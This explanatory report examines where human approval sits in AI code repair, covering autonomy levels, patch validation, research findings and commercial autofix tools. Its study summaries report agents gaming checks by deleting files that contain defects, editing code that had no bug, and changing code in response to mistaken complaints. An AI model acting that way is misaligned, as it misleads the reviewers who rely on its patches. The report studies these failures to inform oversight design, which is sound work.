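# Human Approval and Full Automation in AI Code Repair

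## Background: automated code repair and the points where a person can approve

Automated program repair uses software to fix bugs without a person writing the change. For most of the field's history, the software only suggested fixes, and a programmer read each one and decided whether to use it. Current tools include repair agents, which are language models that read code, run commands and tests, and edit files in a loop until they have a fix to propose. If the people who set it up allow it, an agent can go from a bug report to a deployed fix without anyone's approval. Whether they should allow this depends on the benefits and drawbacks of human approval at each step, so this section describes the steps first.

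### How a fix reaches users

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) uses a tiny broken program as its example. The program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. If the first number is zero, it prints the right answer and then hangs because it keeps subtracting zero.

Someone notices the hang and files a bug report, ideally with the input that caused it. *Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury, 2019) describes how a developer then fixes a bug by hand: they work out what the problem is, find its root cause in the code, think of possible fixes, try one, run the tests, return to debugging if the tests fail, and finally choose a patch, which is a set of changes to source code. This is slower in a large project because much of the code is old or was written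 by other people. The patch for the hanging program is a single line that makes it exit after printing its answer.

A test runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Here the obvious test supplies 0 and 55 and expects the program to print 55 and stop, but that test alone is a poor guide. Weimer and colleagues show a "repair" that passes it by discarding the whole calculation and printing the second number. The repaired program then gives 1029 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 1029, when the correct answer is 21. So developers also rerun the tests that the program passed before the change. A patch that passes every available test is called a plausible patch. It may still not be a correct patch, which also does what the program was meant to do in cases no test covers.

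On a typical team, the developer makes the change on a branch, a separate line of work, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the patch to the project's shared code. According to *About pull requests*, a guide from GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, reviewers can then see the description and discussion, the changed lines, the history of the branch, and the results of automated tests and builds in one place. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the developer updates the patch. A box on the page shows what still prevents the patch from being added, such as a missing approval or a failed check.

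Merging makes the patch part of the shared code. A person can merge it by clicking a button, or auto-merge can do it. GitHub made auto-merge generally available in February 2021. *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* presented the feature as a way to avoid waiting for slow tests just to click the button. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, the merge happens once all required reviews and checks have passed. A person therefore still approves the patch if the project requires a review, but otherwise the patch can enter the shared code when the tests pass, without anyone having read it. Someone with permission to merge has to turn auto-merge on, but may do so before the final version of the patch exists.

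Merged code does not reach users until it is deployed to the servers or phones where it will run. Some teams deploy on a schedule, with a person in charge of each release. Others deploy automatically after every merge, so a person's last chance to reject a change is before it is merged.

### From search to agents

Weimer and colleagues' tool, GenProg, treats repair as a search. It takes a program, at least one test that the program fails, and some tests that it passes. It records which statements each test runs, and concentrates on those that run in the failing test but not in the passing ones. Then it generates variants by deleting, inserting and swapping statements. Every statement it inserts comes from somewhere else in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it in another. Variants that pass more tests are more likely to be kept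 and combined with others, and the search ends with the first variant that passes them all. For the hanging program, the search can insert the needed exit along with a pointless subtraction, which a final step removes. GenProg repaired ten C programs, 63,000 lines in total, in under 200 seconds on average, with success judged only by the tests.

Industrial tools relied more on patterns from past human fixes, and people reviewed their patches. Facebook described its tool SapFix in 2018 in *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*. SapFix handles some crashes by undoing all or part of the change that caused them. For harder ones, it tries templates drawn from engineers' earlier fixes, and if no template fits, it makes small changes to the statement that crashed. It checks that each candidate patch compiles, that the crash is gone and that no new one has appeared.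 It then sends the patch to an engineer and cannot put the fix into production itself. *On the Introduction of Automatic Program Repair in Bloomberg*, by Kirbas, Windels and colleagues, describes how Bloomberg worked with four British universities to bring repair tools to its own code. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, describe both companies' deployments as offering suggestions while people still direct the debugging.

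Language models then changed both how tools write a patch and what chooses the next step. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) now covers 66 systems released between January 2022 and April 2026. It groups them by where the ability to repair comes from and what controls the process. Some systems depend on extra training for repair, and some on a well-built prompt. In a third group, a designer sets the sequence of steps and the model fills them in. In the agentic group, the model itself decides what to do next, such as reading another file, running a test or abandoning an idea. This matters for oversight because a designer who fixes the sequence knows in advance where a person could usefully step in, but nobody knows beforehand which commands an agent will try. In 2019, Le Goues and colleagues wrote that a build system that responds to a failed test by suggesting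 a patch was still fictional as a general practice. An agent can now write the patch, test it and open the pull request.

### Five levels of autonomy

People who automate aircraft and industrial plants have argued for decades about how to share a job with a machine. They describe this sharing in levels of automation, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines by how a person and a machine divide the parts of a task. One scale of these levels goes back to Endsley and Kiris (1995), who studied what happened to people's awareness and decisions when an expert system took over part of a navigation task and then failed. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapted that scale to software work to classify what 448 Microsoft developers wrote about where they did and did not want AI. The table's first three columns follow the adapted scale, and the last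 applies it to the program that hangs on zero.

| Level | Developer | AI | Fixing the hanging program |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: none | Decides and acts | No role | A developer traces the endless loop and writes the missing exit |
| L2: decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | A tool points to the lines that handle zero; the developer writes the patch |
| L3: consensual | Decides and acts | Acts | An agent writes and tests the patch and opens a pull request, which waits for a developer's approval |
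| L4: monitored | Can veto | Decides and acts | The agent merges its patch unless a developer steps in |
| L5: full automation | No role | Decides and acts | The agent merges and deploys the patch, and no developer has to look at it |

On this scale, the action boundary lies between L2 and L3, where AI moves from advising to producing the work itself. The decision-making boundary lies between L3 and L4, where a person's approval is no longer required.

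An L3 agent and an L4 agent may do exactly the same work on the same bug, down to the last character of the patch. They differ in what happens when the developer does nothing. At L3 the patch sits in the queue, perhaps for weeks, while users go on hitting the bug. At L4 it goes through. An inattentive developer therefore causes delay on one side of the boundary and an unread change on the other. (An L3 developer who approves without reading gets the unread change too, with a signature on it.)

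SapFix operates at L3, where the tool acts and an engineer decides. But a team can set a different level for each task and change it at any time. The same agent could work at L4 on spelling mistakes in error messages and at L2 on the code that charges customers' cards.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) sets out a finer scale, with ten levels defined by who performs each of four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. In code repair, those would be watching for failures, drafting candidate patches, choosing among them, and putting the chosen one in place. Choudhuri and colleagues preferred a single ordered scale because it yields one level per task, which lets them compare work as different as bug fixing and mentoring. However, their scale treats approval as a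 single thing, although it takes several forms in practice.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three powers, which a person can hold separately.

While an agent works, it may have to ask its user to approve individual commands, such as installing a package, deleting a file or contacting a server. These requests are called permission prompts, and the agent waits for an answer before running the command. The prompts protect the computer and the data the agent can reach. They do much less for the quality of the fix, because the user sees one step at a time, before the patch exists. They also interrupt the user constantly, and people start approving without reading when a tool interrupts them too often.

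Approving the finished patch is a different task, because the reviewer sees the whole change and its test results. They can ask whether it solves the reported problem and what else it might break. This takes time from somebody who understands that part of the code, and such people are usually scarce. The approval also comes too late to prevent harm the agent does while producing the patch, such as deleting a database.

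A person can also undo a change after it takes effect. On GitHub, as *Reverting a pull request* explains, a person with write access can reverse a merged change, which creates a new pull request containing the reversal. If the reversal conflicts with other changes, somebody may have to reverse individual pieces by hand. For a system already in use, the equivalent is a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. Relying on reversal takes almost none of a person's time when the fix is good. But somebody has to notice when a fix is bad, and the harm done in the meantime, such as a leak of customers' private data, may be permanent.

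These powers can be combined in any way. An agent can run without permission prompts on an isolated machine and still need a reviewer to approve its patch. Another agent's user can approve every command, while the project merges the resulting patch automatically. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a product keeps a human in the loop unless they know which of these powers the human has and when the human can use them.

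A person with the power to approve or reject a patch may not use it well. Kaber and Endsley describe a similar role, in which a person has to understand what another controller has done and then accept or reject it. They argue that people are badly suited to this role because their attention drifts, they come to trust a reliable machine too much, and they lose both their sense of the system's state and the skill to take over. One of their examples is an airliner that crashed while leaving Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps properly, and they relied on an automatic warning, which failed to sound, instead of checking for themselves. A reviewer who approves a patch because the tests passed is relying on an automatic check in much the same way.

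Kaber and Endsley also ran an experiment in which thirty students cleared moving boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its center. The students cleared the most boxes when the computer helped carry out actions and the person alone worked out the strategy. They cleared fewer when the computer also helped propose strategies, and they let the most boxes reach the deadline when they worked entirely by hand. Clearing boxes for ten minutes is very different from reading code, so the result should not carry much weight for software. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a person adds the same safety at every point in a process.

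Repair tools also have to be acceptable to developers. Winter, Nowack and colleagues examined how 260 studies of program repair treat the people meant to use it, and argue that building these tools without considering developers is likely to undermine their deployment. Developers may want to keep approving repairs because approval catches mistakes, because they answer for the code, or because they enjoy fixing it. Better patches would not obviously change the last two reasons. The open questions are therefore at which of these points a person's approval is worth requiring, and why developers want to keep it.

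## How a repair agent writes and checks a fix

The value of human approval depends partly on how good the patch is when the reviewer sees it. By then, the repair agent has usually tested and revised the patch several times, so any remaining mistakes are ones those checks missed.

In an invented example, a wholesaler gives a discount on orders of 100 kg or more, but a programmer has coded the rule as "more than 100". A customer who orders exactly 100 kg pays full price and complains, and someone passes the complaint to a repair agent.

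### From complaint to patch

The agent should begin by reproducing the failure. It reads the complaint, finds the pricing code, and writes a short script that prices a 100 kg order. If the script shows the full price, the bug still exists, and the agent can rerun the script later to check whether a patch works. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* that agents often start patching without trying to reproduce the bug.

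A test is evidence for a fix only if it fails before the patch and passes after it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 recent models. The agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and few runs showed a test failing first and then passing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged fixes that agents had written for slow code. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code. Of 30 merged fixes, 9 brought no significant speedup or made things worse.

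Next the agent has to find the fault. The systems that Yang and colleagues surveyed use evidence such as compiler messages, logs of failing tests, traces of what the program did as it ran, and fault-localization scores, which rank parts of the code by how likely they are to contain the bug. Some systems also look up documentation or earlier fixes. In the discount example, a trace leads straight to the comparison with 100. If that comparison had been right, but a faulty unit conversion had recorded the order as 99.9 kg, the customer would have made the same complaint. An agent that lowered the threshold would then have satisfied the customer but left the conversion wrong for everything else that uses it.

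The model then writes an edit based on the code it has read, the error output and its instructions. To test whether models change more than they need to, Goel and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from each patch and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, the tests still passed without 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch, compared with about 14% for the developers' own patches. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, which gives a reviewer more to read, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation.

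After applying a patch, the agent compiles the program, runs the tests, and may run static analyzers, which inspect code without executing it. These tools detect only the problems they were built to find. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to well-known open-source projects. Most broke a project rule that tests rarely cover, such as which parts of the program may call which others. Nine free analysis tools together detected 8 of the 31. Three models, working alone and unable to compile or run anything, produced a working repair in 26% to 46% of runs. When a commercial checker reported where each violation was and what the repair should achieve, their success rates were 69% to 93%. Because Wynter's company sells that checker and it detected every planted defect, the experiment is weak evidence of how often a team would have such accurate feedback,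 though it is good evidence of how that feedback affects an agent's repairs.

The agents in that experiment sometimes removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it, along with the feature. The largest model did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. Even with the checker's findings, the medium-sized model deleted files in 29 of 125 runs. That number fell to 2 of 125 once Wynter turned on a check for missing files.

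If a check fails, the error goes back to the model, which revises the patch and tries again. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) let several tools revise their work up to ten times. The first three or four revisions brought most of the gains, and those after the fifth to seventh brought almost nothing. The study used cheap models to write code, write tests and translate between languages, so it doesn't justify setting a limit of three revisions in a repair tool. A more useful result is that the gains from each further revision depended more on the tool, including what feedback it gave, than on the model.

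Designers usually set a fixed limit on revisions so that the loop cannot run forever. *JevCoder* (2026) found that after a previously failing check first passed, agents made a median of between 5 and 14 further requests to the model, depending on the setup. The system resolved 45 issues when a separate component judged that the check had succeeded and the program then submitted the patch automatically, compared with 39 when the agent decided when to stop. The difference is small, but stopping early did no visible harm and was cheaper.

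### Why a patch that passes can still be wrong

Suppose the agent changes "more than 100" to "more than 99". The wholesaler's tests, like the programmer who wrote them, deal in whole kilograms.

| Order | Discount due? | Original: more than 100 | Patch: more than 99 | Patch: 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 kg | No | No | No | No |
| 99.5 kg | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| 100 kg | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
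| 101 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both patches pass the tests at 99, 100 and 101 kg, so both are plausible. If the wholesaler sells fractions of a kilogram, only "100 or more" is correct, because the other patch wrongly discounts an order of 99.5 kg. If it sells only whole kilograms, the patches behave identically and both are correct. The tests and the code may not show which is the case, but someone who has seen the warehouse scales would know immediately.

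How often a passing patch is wrong depends on the agent as well as on the tests. Take some invented figures. An agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct, and all 60 pass. The tests let through a quarter of the 40 wrong ones, which is 10. So 70 patches pass, and 10 of them, about 14%, are wrong. In general, if a share *c* of patches is correct and the tests pass a share *q* of the wrong ones, the share of passing patches that are wrong is

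(1 − *c*)*q* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

When an agent writes correct patches 90% of the time, fewer than 3% of the patches that pass the tests are wrong, but with the same tests that share rises to about 37% for an agent that is right 30% of the time. A team that moves an agent from easy bugs to hard ones can therefore merge much worse code even though its tests haven't changed. The team's dashboard would show that fewer patches pass, but not that more of the passing patches are wrong.

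The tests can also fail a correct patch. OpenAI points out that developers often write a pull request's tests to validate one specific change, so those tests can be too strict for a different but equally good solution. If the invented tests rejected 6 of the 60 correct patches, about 16% of the patches that passed would be wrong.

Nobody can calculate *c* from the test results, and the real figures vary a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, the models that Goel and colleagues studied produced plausible patches, meaning patches that passed the tests, on 64% to 89% of tasks. For three older repair tools, between 51% and 63% of plausible patches were correct, according to figures from earlier work that Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared plausible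 patches with the developers' fixes and looked for inputs on which the two behaved differently. Of the patches that behaved differently, 28.6% were certainly incorrect. Many of the others are hard to judge because the bug reports often leave the desired behavior vague.

Goel and colleagues also applied their block-removal method to the developers' patches, and could remove a third of all the code blocks, one at a time, without failing a test. Some of those blocks may have been superfluous, but it's hard to believe they all were, so the tests probably leave much of the code unchecked.

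An agent can add useful tests. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in repaired code, and the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, including some that the benchmark's own tests missed. The benchmark's tests caught 77%, and the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. But the same model writes both the patch and the added tests. If it misreads "from 100 kg" as "more than 99", it is likely to write a test that expects a discount at 99.5 kg, and the patch will pass.

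### Repairing code that has no bug

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a bug to fix. An agent that runs without supervision will also receive mistaken complaints, duplicate reports and reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed, and in those cases it should leave the code unchanged.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens when a model keeps looking for bugs without being told whether any remain. They chose 20 programming-contest problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. In one version, the model read the program and fixed the most important bug or answered that there was none. In the other, it returned the whole file with its corrections. Each result became the input for the next round, for up to 100 rounds. The model saw no test results and no record of its earlier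 edits. The researchers checked the programs against hidden tests.

They measured two rates per round. The repair rate is the chance that an incorrect program becomes correct, and the damage rate is the chance that a correct one becomes incorrect. Both rates apply to every run, because a program that starts out correct can break and later recover. These are the results with randomness in the models' output turned off:

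| Model and type of edit | Correct at start: repair | Correct at start: damage | Incorrect at start: repair | Incorrect at start: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one bug at a time | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one bug at a time | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

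Damage was higher than repair everywhere except where Gemini rewrote whole files that were wrong to begin with. With randomness turned on, all the rates fell, and damage was higher than repair in every case, though sometimes only slightly. Many runs ended in a cycle. In one, the model removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation and then put it back in the next round, each time with an explanation of why the current line was wrong. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so the outcome depended on when the loop stopped.

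Wang-Lin and colleagues found a way to stop Qwen from editing by changing its internal activity, though they did not test a stopping signal from outside the model. They took the average difference between Qwen's activity on programs it confidently judged buggy and its activity on programs it confidently judged clean, and used that difference to steer the model as it worked. When they steered it away from "buggy", it stopped editing altogether. This left all the correct programs intact, but the model repaired none of the incorrect ones. A model that edits less does less damage to correct code but also fixes fewer bugs, and this method offers no way to separate the two effects.

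These rates come from two small, fairly old models working on programs of about 40 lines without tests or error messages, so they do not apply to a current agent that can run the code, though the tendency seems to persist. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developers' fix, so that no code needed to change. The five models still edited the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the agents could run the program and see the fix in the project's history. Giving one of the models more time to reason made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the cause is the training, which consists mostly of tasks where the model has to change something to succeed.

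Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Telling them to reproduce it and then either fix it or leave the code alone raised the share of already-fixed programs they left alone from 65% to 81% for Sonnet and from 61% to 89% for GPT-5.4 mini. But when an earlier patch had fixed the issue only partly or wrongly, the same instruction also made them more likely to leave the code alone, with the rate rising from 71% to 81% for Sonnet and from 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini. Like the steering, the instruction shifts the balance between unnecessary edits and missed fixes.

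Users can also cause needless edits. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents changed source files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints about their work, depending on the model. When the agents first had to record what they had already tested, the range fell to 23% to 50%, because they could ask the user for a concrete failing case.

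Wynter's experiment comes closest to testing an outside signal. When agents had to review five pull requests with nothing wrong in them and fix any problems on their own, they usually edited the code anyway. When told to fix whatever the checker reported, and the checker reported nothing that needed action, they made no code edits in any of 75 runs. The checker decided whether there was anything to fix, so this result doesn't show that the agents' judgment improved. A false alarm from the checker would presumably have led them to edit the code.

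### Judgments by maintainers and by models

The maintainers who decide what goes into a project's shared code judge a patch on more than whether it passes tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests for three Python projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR concluded that they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the previously merged human-written patches they reviewed.

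That half includes patches that maintainers turned down for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, as well as patches that failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, so it doesn't measure how many patches were wrong. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models may well do better, and the FrontierCode benchmark can now measure that. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark grades patches on hidden tests and a list of requirements written by maintainers, and that a patch scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as a blocker. Cognition, which built the benchmark and also sells a coding agent, reported in *Introducing FrontierCode* that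 even the most capable models struggled with it at launch.

Because maintainers' time is scarce, Shi and colleagues at Google tested whether a second model could judge patches for bugs that the company's sanitizers had found. Sanitizers are tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading memory before anything has been stored there. For each bug, a model drafted a rubric that set out the cause and the requirements for a valid fix. One developer corrected the draft and another confirmed the corrections. A model then used the rubric to judge patches that had already passed the test for the bug. Three people judged the same patches independently and settled their differences by discussion.

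| Measure | 81 patches on which all three people agreed at once | All 115 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (kappa: 0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Recall: share of valid patches that the model accepted | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Precision: share of accepted patches that were valid | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The people found only 44 of the 115 patches (38%) valid, although every one had passed its test. Among the patches the model accepted, 65% were valid. Its rejections were more reliable, since 94% of the patches it rejected were invalid. A team could reasonably use such a judge to discard patches before a person looks at them, but should be more cautious about letting it approve them.

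Developers had to correct 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting requirements that a good fix did not need. Without these corrections, agreement over all 115 patches fell from 0.57 to 0.38. People also needed the shared rubrics. When three raters each wrote their own rubrics in a pilot study, their agreement was only 0.31.

The model drafted each rubric from the bug report and a known correct fix, but a new bug has no known correct fix. Shi and colleagues built the method to evaluate repair tools on old bugs, and it suits that purpose well. If it were used to check fixes for new bugs before they enter the shared code, it would have less information than it had in the study, and the study doesn't show how well it would perform.

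### Fuzzing, comparison and proof

A fuzzer tries to cover inputs that no test author thought of. It runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to detect crashes, hangs and illegal memory access. This suits parsers, network code and anything else that accepts data from strangers. It does little for the wholesaler, because a wrong discount doesn't crash the program. A fuzzer could price any number of 99.5 kg orders under the "more than 99" patch without reporting anything. Somebody would first have to write down a property that every price must satisfy, for the fuzzer to check. Even then, a run without failures shows only that the inputs tried so far caused no trouble.

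Comparing the patched program with the old one comes closer to what a reviewer wants to know. A tool runs both versions on the same inputs and lists every difference. With the patch "100 or more", only the price at exactly 100 kg changes. With "more than 99", prices also change at weights such as 99.5 and 99.7 kg, and anyone who knows the discount rule will see the mistake. Goel and colleagues used this kind of comparison on the agents' code blocks that the tests did not need, and 89% of the blocks they examined changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on some nearby input. The comparison cannot show which differences are intended, since a bug fix is supposed to change something, and it cannot reveal a fault that both versions share.

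A formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a person or a model writes a proof that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He would rather have such a proof than a human review of AI-written code.

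Kleppmann expects AI to bring this kind of verification into mainstream use. Even then, a proof guarantees only what its specification covers. Suppose somebody proves that the wholesaler's program cannot crash with a memory error on any order file up to a set size, which no amount of testing could establish. The proof wouldn't cover larger files, and the program could still compute the wrong price.

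People still have to provide the specification. Theorem, a company that works on verified software, argues in *lf-lean* that human review cannot keep up with AI-written code if somebody has to understand each codebase and write its specification separately. It proposes that people define once, for a whole class of tasks, how to generate the specifications. Translating a program into another language is such a class, because the new program must do whatever the old one did. Bug repair is harder to treat this way, because the old program has a bug and so cannot serve as the specification. If someone mistakenly specifies the wholesaler's rule as "a discount on orders of more than 100 kg", a model can prove that the faulty original code is correct.

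## What current tools do before a person must agree

As of late 2026, a typical commercial repair tool writes a patch, runs some checks on it and opens a pull request before anyone has to approve anything. The tools differ in who starts a repair, who edits the code, what the software checks, who merges the result, and who can switch the feature on. Product names do little to distinguish them, since several companies sell quite different features under the name "autofix".

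### From suggestions to pull requests at GitHub

GitHub's repair tools start from its static analyzer, CodeQL, which searches code for security flaws and raises an alert for each one. In August 2024 GitHub released Copilot Autofix, which adds a suggested code change to an alert. Developers can accept the suggestion "wholly, partially, or not at all", according to GitHub's *Now available for free on all public repositories*. For an alert in older code, they can ask for a suggestion and open a pull request with it or commit it directly to the affected branch. The project's code doesn't change until a developer applies the suggestion.

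GitHub's *Copilot Autofix for CodeQL code scanning alerts is now generally available* (2024) reports that developers in the beta test fixed vulnerabilities three times as fast when they had a suggestion, and 12 times as fast for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. These figures measure speed, not correctness. The model may also have produced suggestions mostly for the easier flaws, which developers would have fixed quickly anyway.

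In October 2025 GitHub began letting developers assign a code scanning alert to Copilot's coding agent, but they had to generate a suggestion first, according to GitHub's *Assign code scanning alerts to Copilot for automated fixes in public preview* (2025). Agentic autofix, which entered public preview in July 2026, removed that step. A developer assigns the alert, and the agent explores the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns CodeQL to check that the alert is gone. If it isn't, the agent tries again. It then opens a draft pull request that summarizes the fix and the checks it ran, usually within two to four minutes, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). GitHub will not merge a draft until someone marks it as ready.

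GitHub also accepts the assignment through a programming interface, so a team could write a script that assigns every new alert to Copilot. The first human decision would then come after Copilot had finished the patch.

Rerunning CodeQL is a limited check. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, Copilot uses one standard set of queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert from a team's custom queries or the extended security set. GitHub also does not guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners. A successful rerun shows only that the analyzer no longer detects the flaw. The agents in Wynter's experiment that removed a defect by deleting the whole file could have passed such a check, so a reviewer still has to find out whether the feature works.

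*GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can't Cover* (Smith, 2026) reported the general release of agentic autofix in October 2026. A day later, *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) announced a version for Azure DevOps, another Microsoft service for hosting code. That version also proposes fixes for vulnerable dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on. It can follow a team's written instructions, such as to use an approved helper for checking input, but the team still decides what to merge.

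Developers can also assign fixes in bulk. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* describes how to select up to 25 code quality findings for Copilot to fix on a branch and submit as a pull request. A single approval may then cover 25 fixes. A reviewer who agrees with only 24 of them has to request changes or split the patch, and it would be easy to approve the last one anyway.

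Copilot's agent also needs a person's permission earlier, before the project's own tests run. GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When it pushes code, the project's automated workflows wait until a person clicks a button to run them, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Because this wait delays the test results, GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators drop the approval (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A team that keeps the default has to approve a patch once before testing, mainly to protect its secrets, and again before merging.

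### Patches that go through expert review

Google DeepMind's CodeMender checks its patches far more thoroughly than agentic autofix does, but its developers still follow those checks with human review. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes it as an agent that repairs security flaws using Gemini Deep Think models. It traces a flaw to its cause with a debugger and a code browser. In one example, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements while parsing a file. The final patch changed only a few lines.

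CodeMender then checks the patch with static analysis, fuzzing and comparisons between the old and new programs. It can also use SMT solvers, which work out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. A separate model compares the original and modified code for signs that the patch has broken something, and the agent revises the patch if there are any. People see only the patches that pass these checks.

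The agent can also rewrite code that has no reported bug. Popa and Flynn's team used it on libwebp, a widely used image library, to add annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. An attacker had used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by their owners. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that flaw impossible to exploit.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. As of October 2025, researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and each project's maintainers then decided whether to accept it. The 72 fixes don't include patches that the researchers or maintainers turned down, and without that number it's hard to tell how much the human reviews contributed. The researchers' review mattered much more if they rejected half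 the patches than if they rejected almost none, in which case it was mostly a courtesy to the maintainers.

Facebook's SapFix also left the final decision to an engineer in 2018. The repairs that software can attempt have changed enormously since then, but the human approval step had hardly changed by the time of CodeMender. One difference is that SapFix's reviewers worked for the company that owned the code, while CodeMender sends patches to other people's projects, where a bad patch wastes the time of maintainers who never asked for it.

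Developers have automated more of the repair process where nobody depended on the patched program. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws the organizers had planted in open-source software, without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, which were reported to the software's maintainers. The contest is good evidence that software can detect a flaw and produce a tested patch on its own. It is much weaker evidence about merging patches without approval, because a bad patch in the contest lost a team points but did not harm users.

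### Pipelines that end at a pull request

Some companies let customers set where the tool stops. Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors in running programs, lets a team choose whether its Autofix stops after finding the cause, after planning a fix or after drafting a pull request. The tool also estimates how fixable each issue is, but even very high confidence does not take it past the chosen stopping point. None of the three settings includes merging. This seems sensible, since the software's confidence can affect which issues it takes on without also determining what it is allowed to do.

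SonarSource, which sells the code checker SonarQube, also asks for a decision at the start. When a pull request fails the checker's quality gate (a set of conditions the code must meet), a comment appears with a "Fix automatically" checkbox. According to SonarSource's *Pull request fix suggestions*, ticking the box starts an agent that puts its fixes in a separate pull request to merge into the developer's branch. The developer can therefore reject the agent's fixes without changing the original work.

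Inkitt, an online fiction publisher, built its own pipeline for small, low-risk changes. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a program that takes in a task, runs coding agents in short-lived isolated environments and produces a draft pull request. The program saves its progress, limits retries and restricts what the agents may do. Although skipping review would be most tempting for changes of this kind, Inkitt still requires a person to review and approve each one before it enters the shared code.

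### Bugbot and fixes that nobody requested

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lets software start a repair and, if the developer chooses, add the result to the developer's branch. Its Bugbot tool reviews pull requests and comments on the bugs it finds. With the Autofix feature on, a substantial finding also launches an agent in its own virtual machine, where it tests the software and writes a fix. (Tools such as Claude Code can instead work on the developer's own computer and ask before running a command.) When *Bugbot Autofix* launched in February 2026, Bugbot could either post a preview of the fix, which the developer merged with a command, or push the fix directly to the developer's branch "with no interaction required".

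Cursor's *Bugbot* lists the current Autofix settings as off, a new branch, or the existing branch, and recommends the new branch. Team administrators choose a default, which individual developers can override. Autofix works at L4 when it pushes to the existing branch, because the fix becomes part of the proposed change unless the developer removes it. The pull request must still be merged under the project's rules, so the process can remain at L3 for the shared code. However, a colleague who read the pull request before the push has not read the fix.

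Cursor limits the direct setting to three attempts per pull request. One user with about 20 bugs in a pull request complained that Autofix had stopped partway through. A reply in the forum thread *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr* explained that the cap applies over 24 hours and exists to prevent runaway loops. The cap doesn't apply when fixes go to a new branch, but the team then has more branches to sort through. Some limit is clearly wise, given how often the models in Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment got stuck in loops, but it doesn't improve later attempts.

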